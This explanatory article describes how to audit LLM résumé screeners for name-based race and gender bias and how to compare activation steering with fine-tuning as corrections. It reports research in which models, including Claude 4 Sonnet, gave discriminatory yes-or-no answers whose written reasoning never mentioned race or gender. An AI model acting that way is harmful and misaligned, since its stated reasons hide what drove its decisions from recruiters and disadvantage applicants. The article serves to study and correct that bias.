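# Activation steering and fine-tuning for removing bias in automated hiring: how to test them

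## Automated screening and two ways to correct it

A large language model (LLM), the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can screen job applications. An employer gives the model a résumé and a short instruction, and the model answers yes or no on whether to interview the applicant. If someone submits the same résumé twice, changing only the name from one common among White Americans to one common among Black Americans, the two answers should match, but sometimes they differ.

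In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) examined 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet, a commercial model, gave a different answer when only the signal of race or gender changed. The model wrote out its reasoning before answering but did not mention race or gender in any of the 63 cases, so a recruiter who read the reasoning would have found no sign of a problem. The problem is visible only when the two answers are compared, and an employer normally has just one, because a real applicant applies under one name.

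Two kinds of correction act on the model itself. Activation steering changes the numbers the model computes while it processes a résumé, and fine-tuning retrains the model before anyone uses it. Tests should compare how reliably each one removes the effect of the applicant's name, especially when the job, the employer or the wording of the prompt differs from the material its designers worked with. They should also check that the model's answers still depend on qualifications, because a screener that rejects everyone treats all names alike but is useless.

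### Where language models enter hiring

Employers had software for handling applications long before large language models (LLMs). Applicant tracking systems collect applications, build candidate profiles and move people from one stage to the next. According to *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026), LLM-based tools also extract skills and job histories from free text, match candidates to openings, and assess a résumé against qualifications that a recruiter has approved. Roy and colleagues tried six forms of output, including a yes-or-no decision, a numerical score, a separate assessment of each qualification and a ranking of several candidates. Karvonen and Marks used the yes-or-no form. An *LLM screener* is an LLM that an employer asks to decide whether an applicant should go forward, usually by answering yes or no.

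In many firms a recruiter still makes the formal decision, but this gives applicants limited protection because the screener's output affects which applications the recruiter reads closely. Roy and colleagues also cite an experiment by Wilson and colleagues (2025) in which biased LLM recommendations changed the decisions of the people reviewing them.

Elsewhere there may be no real review at all. *Recruitment rewired* (2026), a report by the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, draws on evidence from more than 30 employers. It mainly found that many employers with automated recruitment are likely relying on decisions without meaningful human involvement. Employers most often automated the early filtering of candidates, according to National Technology News' *ICO warns businesses over use of automated hiring tools*. The employers had volunteered to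 talk, so the evidence shows that the practice exists but not how common it is. "Automation" here also includes tools that are not LLMs.

Adoption figures for 2026 only partly show how common automated screening is. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper based on a nationally representative survey, reports that 18% of US firms used AI in some business function between November 2025 and January 2026. Weighting firms by employment raises the share to 32%, because firms that use AI tend to employ more people. The three most common functions were sales and marketing, strategy and business development, and IT.

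SHRM, a US-based association of human resources (HR) professionals, ran a survey in December 2025 for *The State of AI in HR 2026*. In it, 27% of respondents reported AI use in recruiting, and 39% reported it somewhere in HR. Common uses include résumé screening, candidate matching and writing job postings, according to SHRM's (2026) recap of a forum held in March. The 27% therefore includes much AI use that is not screening and much that does not involve an LLM.

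It also does not apply to employers in general. SHRM left its data unweighted, and it gives the sample as 1,908 people in one place and 1,722 in another. More importantly, 62% of the respondents worked in organizations that used AI somewhere, far above the Census Bureau's 18% of firms, probably because small firms often have no HR professional to answer such a survey. Within the survey, 60% of organizations with at least 5,000 employees had AI in their HR function, against 33% of those with fewer than 100. AI in recruiting is probably still a minority practice among employers, and LLM screening a smaller one. The share of applicants who encounter it may be higher than the share of employers who use it, since large employers handle so many of the applications.

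Studies disagree about how often LLM screeners treat names unequally. Roy and colleagues changed only the names on résumés, using names that signal race or ethnicity and Indian surnames that indicate caste, and found little or no bias in any of the four LLMs they tested. Karvonen and Marks found clear gaps in both commercial and open models when the prompt included realistic details about the employer. The two teams used different résumés, prompts and answer formats, any of which could explain the disagreement.

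### From a résumé to a yes or a no

An LLM first splits text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. A common first name may be one token, and a rarer one two or three. The LLM replaces each token with a vector, a list of several thousand numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of *layers*, typically a few dozen. Each layer uses arithmetic to update every token's vector, partly with information from earlier tokens. The vector the model computes for one token at one layer is an *activation*.

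After the last layer, the model converts the final token's activation into a probability for every possible next token. If the prompt requires a one-word answer, the decision depends on the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". The applicant's name can affect these probabilities even if it appears hundreds of tokens earlier, because each layer lets later tokens draw on information from earlier ones. Information about a degree or a job title reaches the final activation in the same way, and nothing in the arithmetic itself marks the degree as relevant and the name as off limits.

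The *weights* are the numbers that determine what the layers do. Gemma-2 27B, an open model that Karvonen and Marks tested, has about 27 billion of them. Weights stay the same from one applicant to the next, while activations differ for every résumé and aren't needed after the model answers. Steering changes activations and fine-tuning changes weights, which accounts for most of the practical differences between the two methods.

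Developers set the model's weights in two stages. During *pretraining*, the model predicts each next token in a very large amount of text, and the training program adjusts the weights slightly after every batch to make the correct token more probable. During *post-training*, developers continue training on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of material, such as example answers to imitate and ratings of the model's own outputs. Post-training turns the text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions, and developers can also use it to try to train the model not to give discriminatory answers.

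An effect of names on hiring decisions could originate in pretraining or post-training. Pretraining text contains the associations people have written about different groups, and post-training may correct for these too little or too much. The gaps that Karvonen and Marks measured favored Black and female applicants, which one would not expect from a model that simply reproduced historical discrimination. Wherever the effect originates, correcting a finished model means working with its existing weights and activations.

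### Concepts as directions

An activation is a list of numbers, so it can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per number. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside trained models, have found that a concept often corresponds to a *direction* in this space. The more strongly the concept is present in the text, the further the activation lies along that direction.

The standard way to find such a direction is to run the model on two sets of inputs that differ in the concept, such as honest and dishonest statements, average the activations for each set, and subtract one average from the other. When the two sets are applications from two demographic groups, the result is a *demographic direction*. Suppose each activation had two numbers instead of several thousand. If one group averaged (3, 1) and the other (1, 1), the averages would differ only in the first number,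 so the demographic direction would lie along that axis. An edit could then change the first number without affecting any information about skills in the second.

In real activations, the averages reflect anything that differs between the two sets of inputs. If one group's names also suggest a region or a social class, the direction will contain some of that as well. A difference between averages also doesn't prove that the model's answers depend on it. Testing this requires altering the activations along the direction and checking whether the answers change. Karvonen and Marks are careful to claim only a correlation, writing of "race and gender-correlated directions".

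### Prompting, steering and fine-tuning

*Prompting* changes the text given to the model with each request. For example, an employer might add an instruction reminding the model that discrimination is illegal. The weights stay the same, and the activations change only because the text has changed.

*Activation steering* changes the activations directly while the model is running. Before the next layer uses each activation vector, a small piece of code adds to, removes or resets the part of it along a chosen direction. The weights don't change, and the operator can switch the edit off.

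*Fine-tuning* changes the model's weights before the model screens anyone. Developers or employers collect examples of the answers they want and train the model further on them. They can adjust all the weights or use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which needs less computing power because it leaves the original weights fixed and trains small added matrices.

The three methods require different levels of access. Anyone who can write the prompt can add a sentence to it. Steering requires access to the activations, which in practice means using a model with downloadable weights or getting help from the developer. Karvonen and Marks measured bias in both commercial and open models, but applied their edit only to the open ones. Fine-tuning also requires access to the weights, unless the developer offers it as a service. An employer that rents a screener from a software vendor may be unable to steer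 or fine-tune the model, in which case the vendor chooses between the two.

Prompting is the obvious thing to try first because it is easy and immediate. Earlier studies found that a simple anti-bias instruction was enough, but they tested it in a *simple context*, a bare screening prompt with little beyond the application itself. Karvonen and Marks found that such instructions were no longer enough in a *realistic context*, which adds details such as the company's name, a description of its culture or a rule to accept only the top 10% of candidates. An instruction's effect can depend on the text around it, which is the main reason to look at corrections that act on the model itself.

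### Why the comparison is still open

Both corrections depend on examples, which steering uses to compute a direction and fine-tuning uses to train the model. Inputs that resemble those examples are *in-distribution*, and inputs unlike them are *out-of-distribution*. The second term means little unless we specify how the inputs differ, since a correction could work under one kind of change and fail under another. Suppose a team builds a correction from one-paragraph descriptions of invented software engineers. A full résumé is then out-of-distribution in length and format, and a nursing vacancy is out-of-distribution in occupation. An application that hints at race through a college affiliation is out-of-distribution in the kind of signal it contains.

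Employers will meet such changes constantly, because nobody can collect examples of every vacancy in advance. Steering with a single edit depends on the model representing race or gender in much the same way whatever the prompt says. If the representation shifts with the setting, or the model also encodes the attribute in some way that the edit misses, part of the bias will remain. Fine-tuning does not require finding the right direction, since training can alter whatever part of the computation affects the answers. However, the model may learn something narrower than intended, such as disregarding names only in prompts that look like the training prompts. Reasoning alone cannot settle which weakness matters more in hiring.

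In June 2025, Karvonen and Marks applied steering to realistic hiring tests. They computed their steering directions from synthetic scenarios and used them on real résumés, with company details in the prompt, to test the method out-of-distribution. They compared steering with prompting but not with fine-tuning, which would have required running the same tests on a copy of the model retrained to ignore race and gender. They allowed that targeted training might eventually fix some of the problem. Their experiment can therefore help an employer choose between steering and a better-worded prompt, but it offers no direct evidence on whether an employer that has downloaded an open model should steer it or retrain it.

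## What a résumé correspondence audit measures in a language model

Comparing steering with fine-tuning requires a measure of how much an applicant's name changes an LLM screener's decisions. Researchers borrowed one from labor economics called the *correspondence audit*, in which they send out matched job applications that differ only in a signal of group membership, usually the name, and compare the responses. Social scientists have tested human decision-makers this way for about fifty years and still argue about what the results prove. Some of their objections are weaker when a language model does the screening, but others apply just as much.

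### Fictitious applicants, real employers

Economists used to look for discrimination mainly in survey data, by comparing the earnings or employment of Black and White workers with similar education and experience. But employers know things about applicants that surveys leave out, so any remaining difference could reflect discrimination or something the researchers couldn't see. Bertrand and Mullainathan avoided this problem in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004) by writing the applications themselves.

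Bertrand and Mullainathan answered more than 1,300 newspaper ads in Boston and Chicago for sales, administrative, clerical and customer service jobs, sending nearly 5,000 résumés adapted from those of real job seekers. Each employer typically received two stronger résumés and two weaker ones. The researchers randomly gave one of each a distinctively Black name, such as Lakisha Washington, and gave the other two distinctively White names, such as Emily Walsh. They chose the names from Massachusetts birth records, then asked people in public places in Chicago which race each name suggested. They excluded Maurice and Jerome because many people did not identify them as Black names, even though they were distinctively Black in the birth records.

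Employers called back 9.65% of applicants with White names and 6.45% of those with Black names, a gap of 3.20 percentage points. That is about one callback per 10 applications for White names and one per 15 for Black names. An extra year of experience raised the callback rate by about 0.4 points, so having a White name raised it by as much as roughly eight more years of experience.

The gap can be attributed to the name because names were assigned at random. An employer who received the same résumé under two names would probably have noticed, so the four résumés had to differ in other ways. But each résumé was as likely to carry a Black name as a White one, so over thousands of applications the differences in content balance out, and the gap measures the average effect of the name on callbacks. It doesn't show what a particular employer would have done with the same résumé under another name,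 because nobody observes that.

In *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022), Kline, Rose and Walters repeated the experiment on a much larger scale. They sent more than 83,000 applications to entry-level jobs at 108 large companies, with up to 125 jobs per company and normally four Black-White pairs per job. Within 30 days, employers had contacted 25.1% of the White-named applicants and 23.0% of the Black-named ones, a gap of about 2.1 percentage points. The gap varied a good deal between companies, with a standard deviation of 1.9 points.

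For gender, Kline and colleagues found almost no gap on average but even more variation across companies, with a standard deviation of 2.7 points. Some companies favored men and others favored women, and the two roughly canceled out. An average of zero can hide a lot of unequal treatment, and the same can happen within a single language model.

### What the critics say

First names can signal class as well as race. *How Black Are Lakisha and Jamal?* (Gaddis, 2017) uses New York birth records to show how closely the two are linked. About 92% of boys named DaQuan have Black mothers, as do about 92% of boys named Jabari, but only 12.8% of the mothers who chose DaQuan had any college education, compared with 56.8% of those who chose Jabari. An employer who prefers Jabari to DaQuan is probably not reacting to race.

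An audit could remove the class signal by using only middle-class Black names, but this may also weaken the racial signal. Gaddis asked thousands of people online which race they associated with various names. They were less likely to identify names as Black if highly educated Black mothers tended to choose them (Jalen and Nia, for example, rather than DaShawn and Tanisha). Distinctively Black names are also uncommon. Only 18.9% of Black children born in New York between 1994 and 2012 had a first name that Black mothers chose more often than White mothers did, so an audit that relies on such names provides little evidence about how employers treat a Black applicant named Joshua.

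Bertrand and Mullainathan checked whether employers were reacting to social class. If they were, Black names associated with more educated mothers should have received more callbacks, but the correlation was negative in all four groups of names, from −0.03 for White men to −0.60 for Black men. None of the correlations was statistically significant, and with about nine names per group the test was weak. Kline and colleagues used many more names and also found no clear differences between first names of the same race and gender. These checks make class an unlikely explanation for the whole gap, but they only compare names within a group, such as Lakisha with Kenya, so they can't show whether all the Black names suggest a lower class than all the White ones. Among the female names that Bertrand and Mullainathan used, an average of 91.7% of the mothers of White girls had finished high school,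 compared with 61.0% of the mothers of Black girls. Crabtree et al. (2022) noted that few studies had examined whether names send signals other than race.

In 1993, the economists James Heckman and Peter Siegelman raised the problem that a callback gap can arise even when an employer believes Black and White applicants are equally good on average. The gap can arise just because the employer believes that qualities a résumé doesn't show, such as reliability, vary more among White applicants.

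Neumark, in *Detecting Discrimination in Audit and Correspondence Studies*, set out the argument formally in 2012. The employer calls an applicant back if the value of the credentials on the résumé, βX, plus the unseen qualities, exceeds some bar c. Discrimination enters as a penalty γ, a negative number that the employer adds for Black applicants. If the unseen qualities follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the callback rates are:

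- White applicants: Φ((βX − c) / σ_W)
- Black applicants: Φ((βX + γ − c) / σ_B)

Here Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. If γ is zero, so that there is no penalty, and the résumés fall one unit short of the bar, then with σ_W = 1 and σ_B = 0.8 the employer calls back Φ(−1) = 15.9% of White applicants and Φ(−1.25) = 10.6% of Black applicants. The audit measures a gap of more than 5 points in favor of White applicants. If the researchers had instead written résumés one unit above the bar, the rates would be 84.1% and 89.4%, and the same employer would seem to favor Black applicants. This is because the average applicant in both groups would then clear the bar, and the group with the wider spread would have more people below it.

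Neumark's correction uses the fact that an improvement in credentials, X, moves the callback rate less when the spread, σ, is larger. If researchers vary the quality of the résumés, they can compare the effect of credentials on each group's callback rate, use that to estimate the ratio of the two spreads, and then solve for γ. Bertrand and Mullainathan happened to vary résumé quality, and better résumés raised callbacks from 8.50% to 10.79% for White names but only from 6.19% to 6.70% for Black names.

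The correction assumes that employers value a given credential equally, whoever holds it. An employer who discounts the achievements of Black applicants would produce the same pattern, and the method would wrongly treat it as a difference in spread. Using several credentials provides a partial check, because a difference in spread should shrink all their effects by the same factor.

The problem matters in practice. In 2019 Neumark and Rich, in *Do Field Experiments on Labor and Housing Markets Overstate Discrimination?*, reanalyzed the ten earlier experiments that had suitable data. The housing results held up, but just over half of the labor-market estimates fell to near zero, lost statistical significance or changed sign.

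Bertrand and Mullainathan acknowledged that their experiment measured callbacks rather than job offers. Fewer interviews probably mean fewer offers, but the experiment didn't measure how many fewer, or any effect on pay.

### When one model evaluates both versions

A language model has no access to earlier conversations unless someone supplies the text. A researcher can therefore give it the same application twice, changing only the name, without the risk that it will detect the repetition. This was impossible with human employers. Because both answers are available for each application, the researcher can calculate the interview-rate gap by counting pairs. If *N* is the number of pairs, *b* the number in which only the White-named version gets a yes, and *c* the number in which only the Black-named version does, then the gap is (*b* − *c*) / *N*. Pairs with identical answers add nothing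 to *b* − *c*. The *b* + *c* pairs with different answers are called *discordant pairs*.

Most of the Heckman-Siegelman objection does not apply to a language model audit, because it concerns inferring an employer's motives from callbacks. A developer correcting a screener does not need to know whether the name lowers the model's estimate of an applicant or makes that estimate less certain, since neither should happen. Only the name changes between résumés, so the name caused any systematic difference in the model's answers.

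The hiring bar still affects the result, however. A name can only flip a decision that was already close, so the size of the gap, and possibly its direction, depends on how many applications are close calls. A screener that accepts nearly everyone and one that accepts one applicant in ten will show different gaps even if the name affects their assessments in the same way. With an open model, researchers can avoid this problem by also recording the probabilities of "Yes" and "No", which change with the name even when the answer stays the same. Neumark similarly argues that discrimination in human audits is easier to identify from a continuous outcome, such as a price quote.

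Class also remains a confound. A model trained on much of the internet has presumably learned what the name DaQuan suggests about income as well as race. Researchers can check that a name signals race by asking the model to guess the applicant's race, but a correct guess doesn't show that the model inferred only race. It helps to use many names per racial group, with a range of class associations in each.

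A yes from an LLM screener is even further from a job than an employer's phone call, because a recruiter may overrule it. But steering and fine-tuning act on that yes or no, so it is a reasonable outcome for comparing them.

A language model can give different answers to the same request, as *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) notes in its review of the field. Some discordant pairs may therefore have nothing to do with the name. These random flips are equally likely in both directions, so they don't bias the gap, but they make a model look more sensitive to names than it is. Auditors can estimate how common they are by submitting some applications twice under the same name.

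### Fourteen models on the same applications

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) applied the design of Kline and colleagues to fourteen language models. They took about 6,000 real ads for entry-level jobs and created four pairs of fictitious applicants for each. The applicants in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender but different names. Each prompt gave the ad's company, job title, location and date, followed by one applicant's profile, and asked for a "yes" or "no" to a phone screen. Each model evaluated 24,024 Black-White pairs, and thirteen of the models also evaluated 48,048 pairs for gender.

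The oldest model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo from 2023, accepted only the White-named applicant in 953 pairs and only the Black-named applicant in 443. The difference of 510 pairs, out of 24,024, is an interview-rate gap of +2.12 percentage points.

To judge whether chance could produce this, Gao and colleagues used McNemar's test, which looks only at the discordant pairs. If names made no difference, each of these would be equally likely to fall on either side, like a coin toss. The test statistic is

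(|*b* − *c*| − 1)² / (*b* + *c*) = (510 − 1)² / 1,396 ≈ 186.

By chance alone, the statistic would exceed 3.84 only one time in twenty. A value of 186 rules out chance for all practical purposes.

McNemar's test treats the pairs as independent, but these pairs are not fully independent. Four pairs share each job ad, and a model may treat all four alike if the ad is demanding. If the four always gave the same result, the 24,024 pairs would contain no more information than 6,006. Gao and colleagues handled this by *clustering* on the job ad. They drew 6,006 ads at random with replacement, keeping the four pairs of each ad together, recomputed the gap, and repeated this 2,000 times. The middle 95% of the results ran from +1.82 to +2.43 points. They also averaged the four differences within each ad and tested the 6,006 averages.

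Clustering by ad didn't visibly change the interval in this case, compared with treating all 24,024 pairs as independent. Researchers should still do it, because nobody knows in advance how alike the pairs will be. It also doesn't account for everything that pairs share. The same names recur across many ads, so if a model reacts oddly to one name, that reaction affects many pairs.

None of the thirteen later models significantly favored White names. Seven clearly favored Black names, by up to 3.01 points. Two more, Gemini-2.5-flash and Grok-4.1-fast, did so by about 0.4 points, but testing fourteen models will make some small gaps look significant by chance, and neither result remains significant after correcting for this. The other four showed no clear gap. The gender results look similar. GPT-3.5-turbo favored men by 1.92 points, ten of the other twelve favored women, and two showed no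 clear gap. The table shows seven of the fourteen models. An asterisk marks a gap that chance could explain, and the yes-rates come from the race comparison.

| Model | Yes-rate | Race gap (points) | Only White-named accepted | Only Black-named accepted | Gender gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 91% | +2.12 | 953 | 443 | +1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 25% | −0.35* | 1,099 | 1,183 | −5.80 |
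| GPT-4o-mini | 48% | −0.61 | 381 | 527 | −1.85 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 42% | −3.01 | 1,460 | 2,183 | −0.84 |
| GPT-oss-120b | 13% | −0.16* | 1,382 | 1,421 | −0.68 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 53% | −0.67 | 193 | 354 | −0.18 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 78% | −0.14* | 871 | 904 | +0.11* |

Gao and colleagues write that GPT-3.5-turbo's race gap exceeds the 1.6-point gap they cite from the field experiment. But the main figure Kline and colleagues report for that experiment is 2.1 points, which is about the same as the model's gap. The two gaps are also hard to compare because the employers contacted about a quarter of applicants, while the model accepted 91%. The model rejected about 8% of the White-named applicants and 10% of the Black-named ones, so a Black name raised the chance of rejection by roughly a quarter.

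GPT-oss-120b has almost no race gap, but it gave different answers to the two applicants in 2,803 pairs, nearly 12% of the total. Since it accepted only about 13% of applicants, something like 45% of its acceptances went to one applicant in a pair while it rejected the other. Gemma-4-31B has a clear gap but far fewer discordant pairs, just over 2%, and an applicant might reasonably prefer it. GPT-oss-120b may be reacting to individual names in ways that average out across race, or its answers may be partly random. Gao and colleagues don't explain why its acceptance rate was about 13% in the race comparison and 45% in the gender comparison, so its results need particular caution. Any report of results should give the number of discordant pairs alongside the gap, because a correction could close the gap while the model still changes its decisions when the name changes.

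### Why the studies disagree

Gao and colleagues interpret their results to mean that older models reproduced the preference for White applicants in their pretraining text, later post-training overcorrected, and the newest methods are bringing models back toward neutral. OpenAI's models fit this explanation well, going from +2.12 points (favoring White names) to −0.61 and then −0.14. But GLM-5.1, the most recent model in the study, favors Black names by 1.60 points, and GPT-3.5-turbo is the only evidence for the claim about older models. Gao and colleagues did not compare the same model before and after post-training, which would test the explanation directly.

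In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues started with 801 real applications for teaching jobs in a Texas school district. They made eight versions of each application, one for each combination of four racial groups and two genders, by changing the name, title and pronouns. They also gave every version a randomly chosen Texas university, so that the real one wouldn't identify the applicant. Eight models then rated each version from 1 to 5. The models rated women moderately higher than men, and generally rated Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants moderately higher than White ones.

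One of the eight was GPT-3.5, the same model family that favored White and male applicants in the study by Gao and colleagues. The eight also included GPT-4, Claude 2 and Mistral 7B, which date from 2023 as well, though the Mistral models showed smaller racial differences. The age of a model therefore can't be the whole explanation. The two teams may have used different versions of GPT-3.5, but that alone probably wouldn't reverse the direction of the bias for both race and gender.

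The task is a more likely reason. Gaebler and colleagues gave the models full résumés and transcripts of video interviews, and asked for a written summary before the rating. They tested some of these choices on GPT-3.5 by removing the transcripts, dropping the summary, rewording the prompt, and replacing the racially diverse Texas district with a mostly White one in West Virginia. The pattern persisted each time, and also when they told the model to follow federal anti-discrimination guidance. The remaining candidates are the occupation, the real résumés and the rating scale. The scale could matter a lot because GPT-3.5-turbo accepted 91% of the applicants in the yes-or-no test, so its gap there reflects only the weakest-looking profiles, while an average rating includes all of them.

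Two other studies, both summarized by Keita and colleagues, add to the disagreement. An and colleagues (2025) had a GPT model score about 361,000 résumés. Like the newer models above, it gave higher scores to women, but it gave lower scores to Black men. A study that averages over men and women could miss the disadvantage for Black men, because an advantage for Black women can cancel it. Kline and colleagues found that human employers instead penalized Black names more when the applicant was a woman.

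Wilson and Caliskan (2024) found the opposite pattern from the recent yes-or-no results. They tested three embedding models, which turn a text into a vector so that software can retrieve the résumés closest to a job description. These models favored female-associated names in only 11.1% of comparisons. This percentage doesn't measure a gap in interview rates or how large the differences were. Developers generally train embedding models to match texts, with less attention to whether the output would offend anyone. If post-training moved chatbots toward women and Black applicants, embedding models should lack that shift. The result is consistent with Gao and colleagues' explanation, but also with several others.

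The same model can favor men or women depending on which output the audit measures. Keita and colleagues made twelve versions of 2,484 résumés and asked five models to estimate a salary for each, once as an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior HR expert. The male versions received higher average estimates in all ten combinations of model and role, by 0.98% to 2.82%. As the ordinary recruiter, GPT-4o-mini estimated salaries $899 higher for the male versions, but in the yes-or-no test it favored women by 1.85 points.

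These two findings conflict less than they seem to. Keita and colleagues also varied the wording, calling men "decisive" and women "empathetic", for example. When they used identical wording for both, the male name, title and pronouns still raised the salary estimate in three of four models for the ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four for the senior expert. A salary estimate may also reflect what the model has learned about actual pay, where men earn more, which is separate from whom it would select for interview. An employer that uses a model for both tasks could still interview more women and offer them lower salaries.

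The model's age, the task and the metric probably all contribute to the disagreement, but no study has varied them one at a time. The prompt also matters, since Karvonen and Marks found larger gaps when they added details about the employer. A correction that simply makes a model more favorable to Black applicants would have narrowed the gap for GPT-3.5-turbo in the yes-or-no test and widened it for Llama-3.1-8B. Researchers therefore have to measure the gap on the model, prompt and output they mean to correct, then check whether the correction moves it toward zero, whichever group the model favored at first.

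### Equal treatment and equal selection rates

American law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination, disparate treatment and disparate impact, and a correspondence audit detects only the first. *Disparate treatment* means treating people differently because of a protected characteristic such as race or sex, which Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids in employment. Kline and colleagues argue that an employer whose decision to contact an applicant depends on perceived race has engaged in disparate treatment, whatever the motive, though they doubt that audit statistics alone would win a lawsuit. *Disparate impact* means using a requirement that looks neutral but excludes one group more than another. In 2019, for instance, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces these laws, sued a trucking company over a physical test that allegedly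 screened out women.

The usual first check for disparate impact is the *four-fifths rule*. An analyst divides the selection rate of one group of real applicants by the highest rate of any group. The EEOC generally treats a ratio of 80% or lower as a warning sign.

A screener can pass either check and fail the other. Suppose 100 White and 100 Black applicants apply for a job, and the screener ignores names and accepts everyone with five years of experience in the industry. If 60 White and 40 Black applicants have that experience, the Black selection rate is 67% of the White rate (40 / 60), and the screener fails the four-fifths rule. An audit would find no difference in treatment, because swapping the names changes no decisions. Whether the experience requirement is lawful depends largely on whether the job needs it.

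By contrast, GPT-3.5-turbo accepted about 90% of the Black-named applicants and 92% of the White-named ones, a ratio of nearly 98%, far above the threshold. But the applicants were identical apart from their names, so the whole difference was unequal treatment. If the rule were applied to the fictitious applicants in the two field experiments, it would flag the employers that Bertrand and Mullainathan tested, whose ratio was 67%, and pass those that Kline and colleagues tested, whose ratio was 92%. The threshold is easier to meet when selection rates are high, because a gap of a few percentage points is then proportionally small.

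Removing the influence of names may do little to reduce disparate impact. Gaebler and colleagues compared the selection ratios for the real teaching applicants before and after deleting names, pronouns and other obvious signs of race and gender, and the ratios hardly changed. The models could still infer race and gender accurately from the remaining text, so group membership could still have mattered. Steering and fine-tuning face the same limit if their designers test them only by swapping names.

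Courts and regulators use both ideas. In June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, which sells AI screening software, must face class-action claims that its algorithms discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers. The ruling does not decide whether the claims are true. Gao and colleagues call the case the first federal class action against such tools. New York City's Local Law 144, in effect since July 2023, requires employers that use automated hiring tools to obtain an independent bias audit and publish the results. Gaebler and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the law did not require employers to act on a disparity and let them decide whether it covered them. They also reported that only nineteen audits linked to the law appeared in its first six months. Those audits report ratios of selection rates, so an employer could publish a figure close to 100% even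 if its screener changes its answer when the name on a résumé changes.

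## How realistic the test applicants and job contexts need to be

Audits of language models probably disagree partly because researchers invent or collect different applicants and include different information about the job in the prompt. When researchers compare steering with fine-tuning, poorly chosen applicants or job information can make either correction look better or worse than it is.

The choice of test applicants and job contexts affects three kinds of validity. A test has *internal validity* if changing the name changes only the intended signal. A name may also suggest social class, for instance, or clash with the rest of the résumé. A test has *construct validity* if the score measures what it is supposed to measure. A yes is supposed to reflect a judgment of the applicant's qualifications, so a yes-rate means little if the model can't tell strong applicants from weak ones. A test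 has *external validity* if the result would hold in the screening an employer actually runs. Realism mainly helps external validity, and it can hurt internal validity because almost any realistic detail on a résumé also hints at who wrote it.

### The same résumés in two contexts

The main evidence that context matters comes from Karvonen and Marks. They adapted two earlier studies of anti-bias instructions, by Tamkin and colleagues and by Veldanda and colleagues (both 2023). They took 120 IT résumés from Veldanda and colleagues and dropped nine that were longer than 12,000 characters, to save memory. They presented each of the remaining 111 under Black and White, male and female names, with matching pronouns.

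Every prompt told the model that it was a candidate screening agent and included one of four anti-bias instructions:

1. a short reminder that discrimination is illegal
2. a stronger warning, taken from Tamkin and colleagues, that forbids favoring disadvantaged groups as well as discriminating against them
3. advice to check for hidden assumptions, such as a job requirement that might exclude protected groups without good reason
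4. a three-paragraph statement on fairness, which says that favoring applicants by race is wrong in either direction

The culture text in the realistic context came from companies' public careers pages. The table gives results, averaged over the four instructions, for the simple context and for Meta's careers page. A negative gap means the model favored Black or female applicants.

| Model | Yes-rate, simple | Yes-rate, Meta | Race gap, simple | Race gap, Meta | Gender gap, simple | Gender gap, Meta |
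|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 87% | 40% | −1.9 | −11.6 | +0.3 | −6.8 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 86% | 53% | +0.7 | −10.3 | −0.9 | −2.6 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 93% | 83% | −0.5 | −3.8 | −0.2 | −2.0 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 95% | 80% | −0.5 | −2.1 | −0.2 | −0.3 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 84% | 68% | −1.1 | −8.9 | −1.1 | −4.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 80% | 49% | −0.5 | −8.4 | −0.7 | −2.6 |
| GPT-4o | 75% | 59% | −1.1 | −6.6 | −3.8 | −6.1 |

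All seven models favored Black applicants over white applicants once the prompt described Meta, by nearly 12 points in the worst case. Under a single instruction, the gap reached 15 points. Karvonen and Marks describe the bias in the simple context as near zero, which is right for race, but GPT-4o already favored women by almost 4 points in that context.

They also told the model that the job attracts more than 200 applications, that the company can interview only ten people, and that the model should accept roughly the top 10%. These instructions are inconsistent, because ten out of 200 is 5%. With this selective hiring rule and General Motors' culture text, the four open models favored Black applicants by 2.5 to 5.7 points.

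The answer format also affected the size of the bias. With the Meta text, the commercial models favored Black applicants by 7 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no. When they first wrote a sentence or two of reasoning, the gap almost disappeared for Gemini and fell to 2.4 points for Claude and 3.8 for GPT-4o. Karvonen and Marks write that reasoning eliminated the bias, which overstates the result for GPT-4o. The Claude result also compares two different models, since they used Claude 3.5 Sonnet for the reasoning runs and Claude 4 Sonnet for the direct answers. Adding the selectivity rule to the reasoning format raised the gaps to between 4.6 and 7.8 points.

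In one pair of answers, Claude 4 Sonnet accepted a military IT specialist named Tamika Williams and rejected the same résumé under the name Todd Baker. Its reasoning included a poor résumé format both times, but it rated Williams's experience as strong enough to make up for this, while it counted the format and the lack of recent technology against Baker.

### Why the gaps appeared

Karvonen and Marks suspected that Meta's careers page was causing the gaps. Its language about welcoming people from all backgrounds might combine with an instruction against discrimination and push the model toward minority applicants. When they deleted that part of the page and reran the three commercial models, gaps of similar size remained. The gaps also appeared with text from Palantir, a data-analytics company, and a job in Texas. The Palantir result is weaker evidence because the company also asks for people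 with a wide range of backgrounds in that text.

Several readers who discussed the paper online thought that post-training had overcorrected, which is also the explanation Gao and colleagues favor. One added that developers have little reason to correct this, because bias in the other direction would bring them worse publicity. Another suggestion was that a model trained to write like an educated person also picks up the left-leaning views common among educated people on the internet. A third was that the model imitates the kind of screening tool a company like Meta would be likely to use. If so, the gap should shrink or reverse for a company with a different reputation, but nobody in the discussion had tested this.

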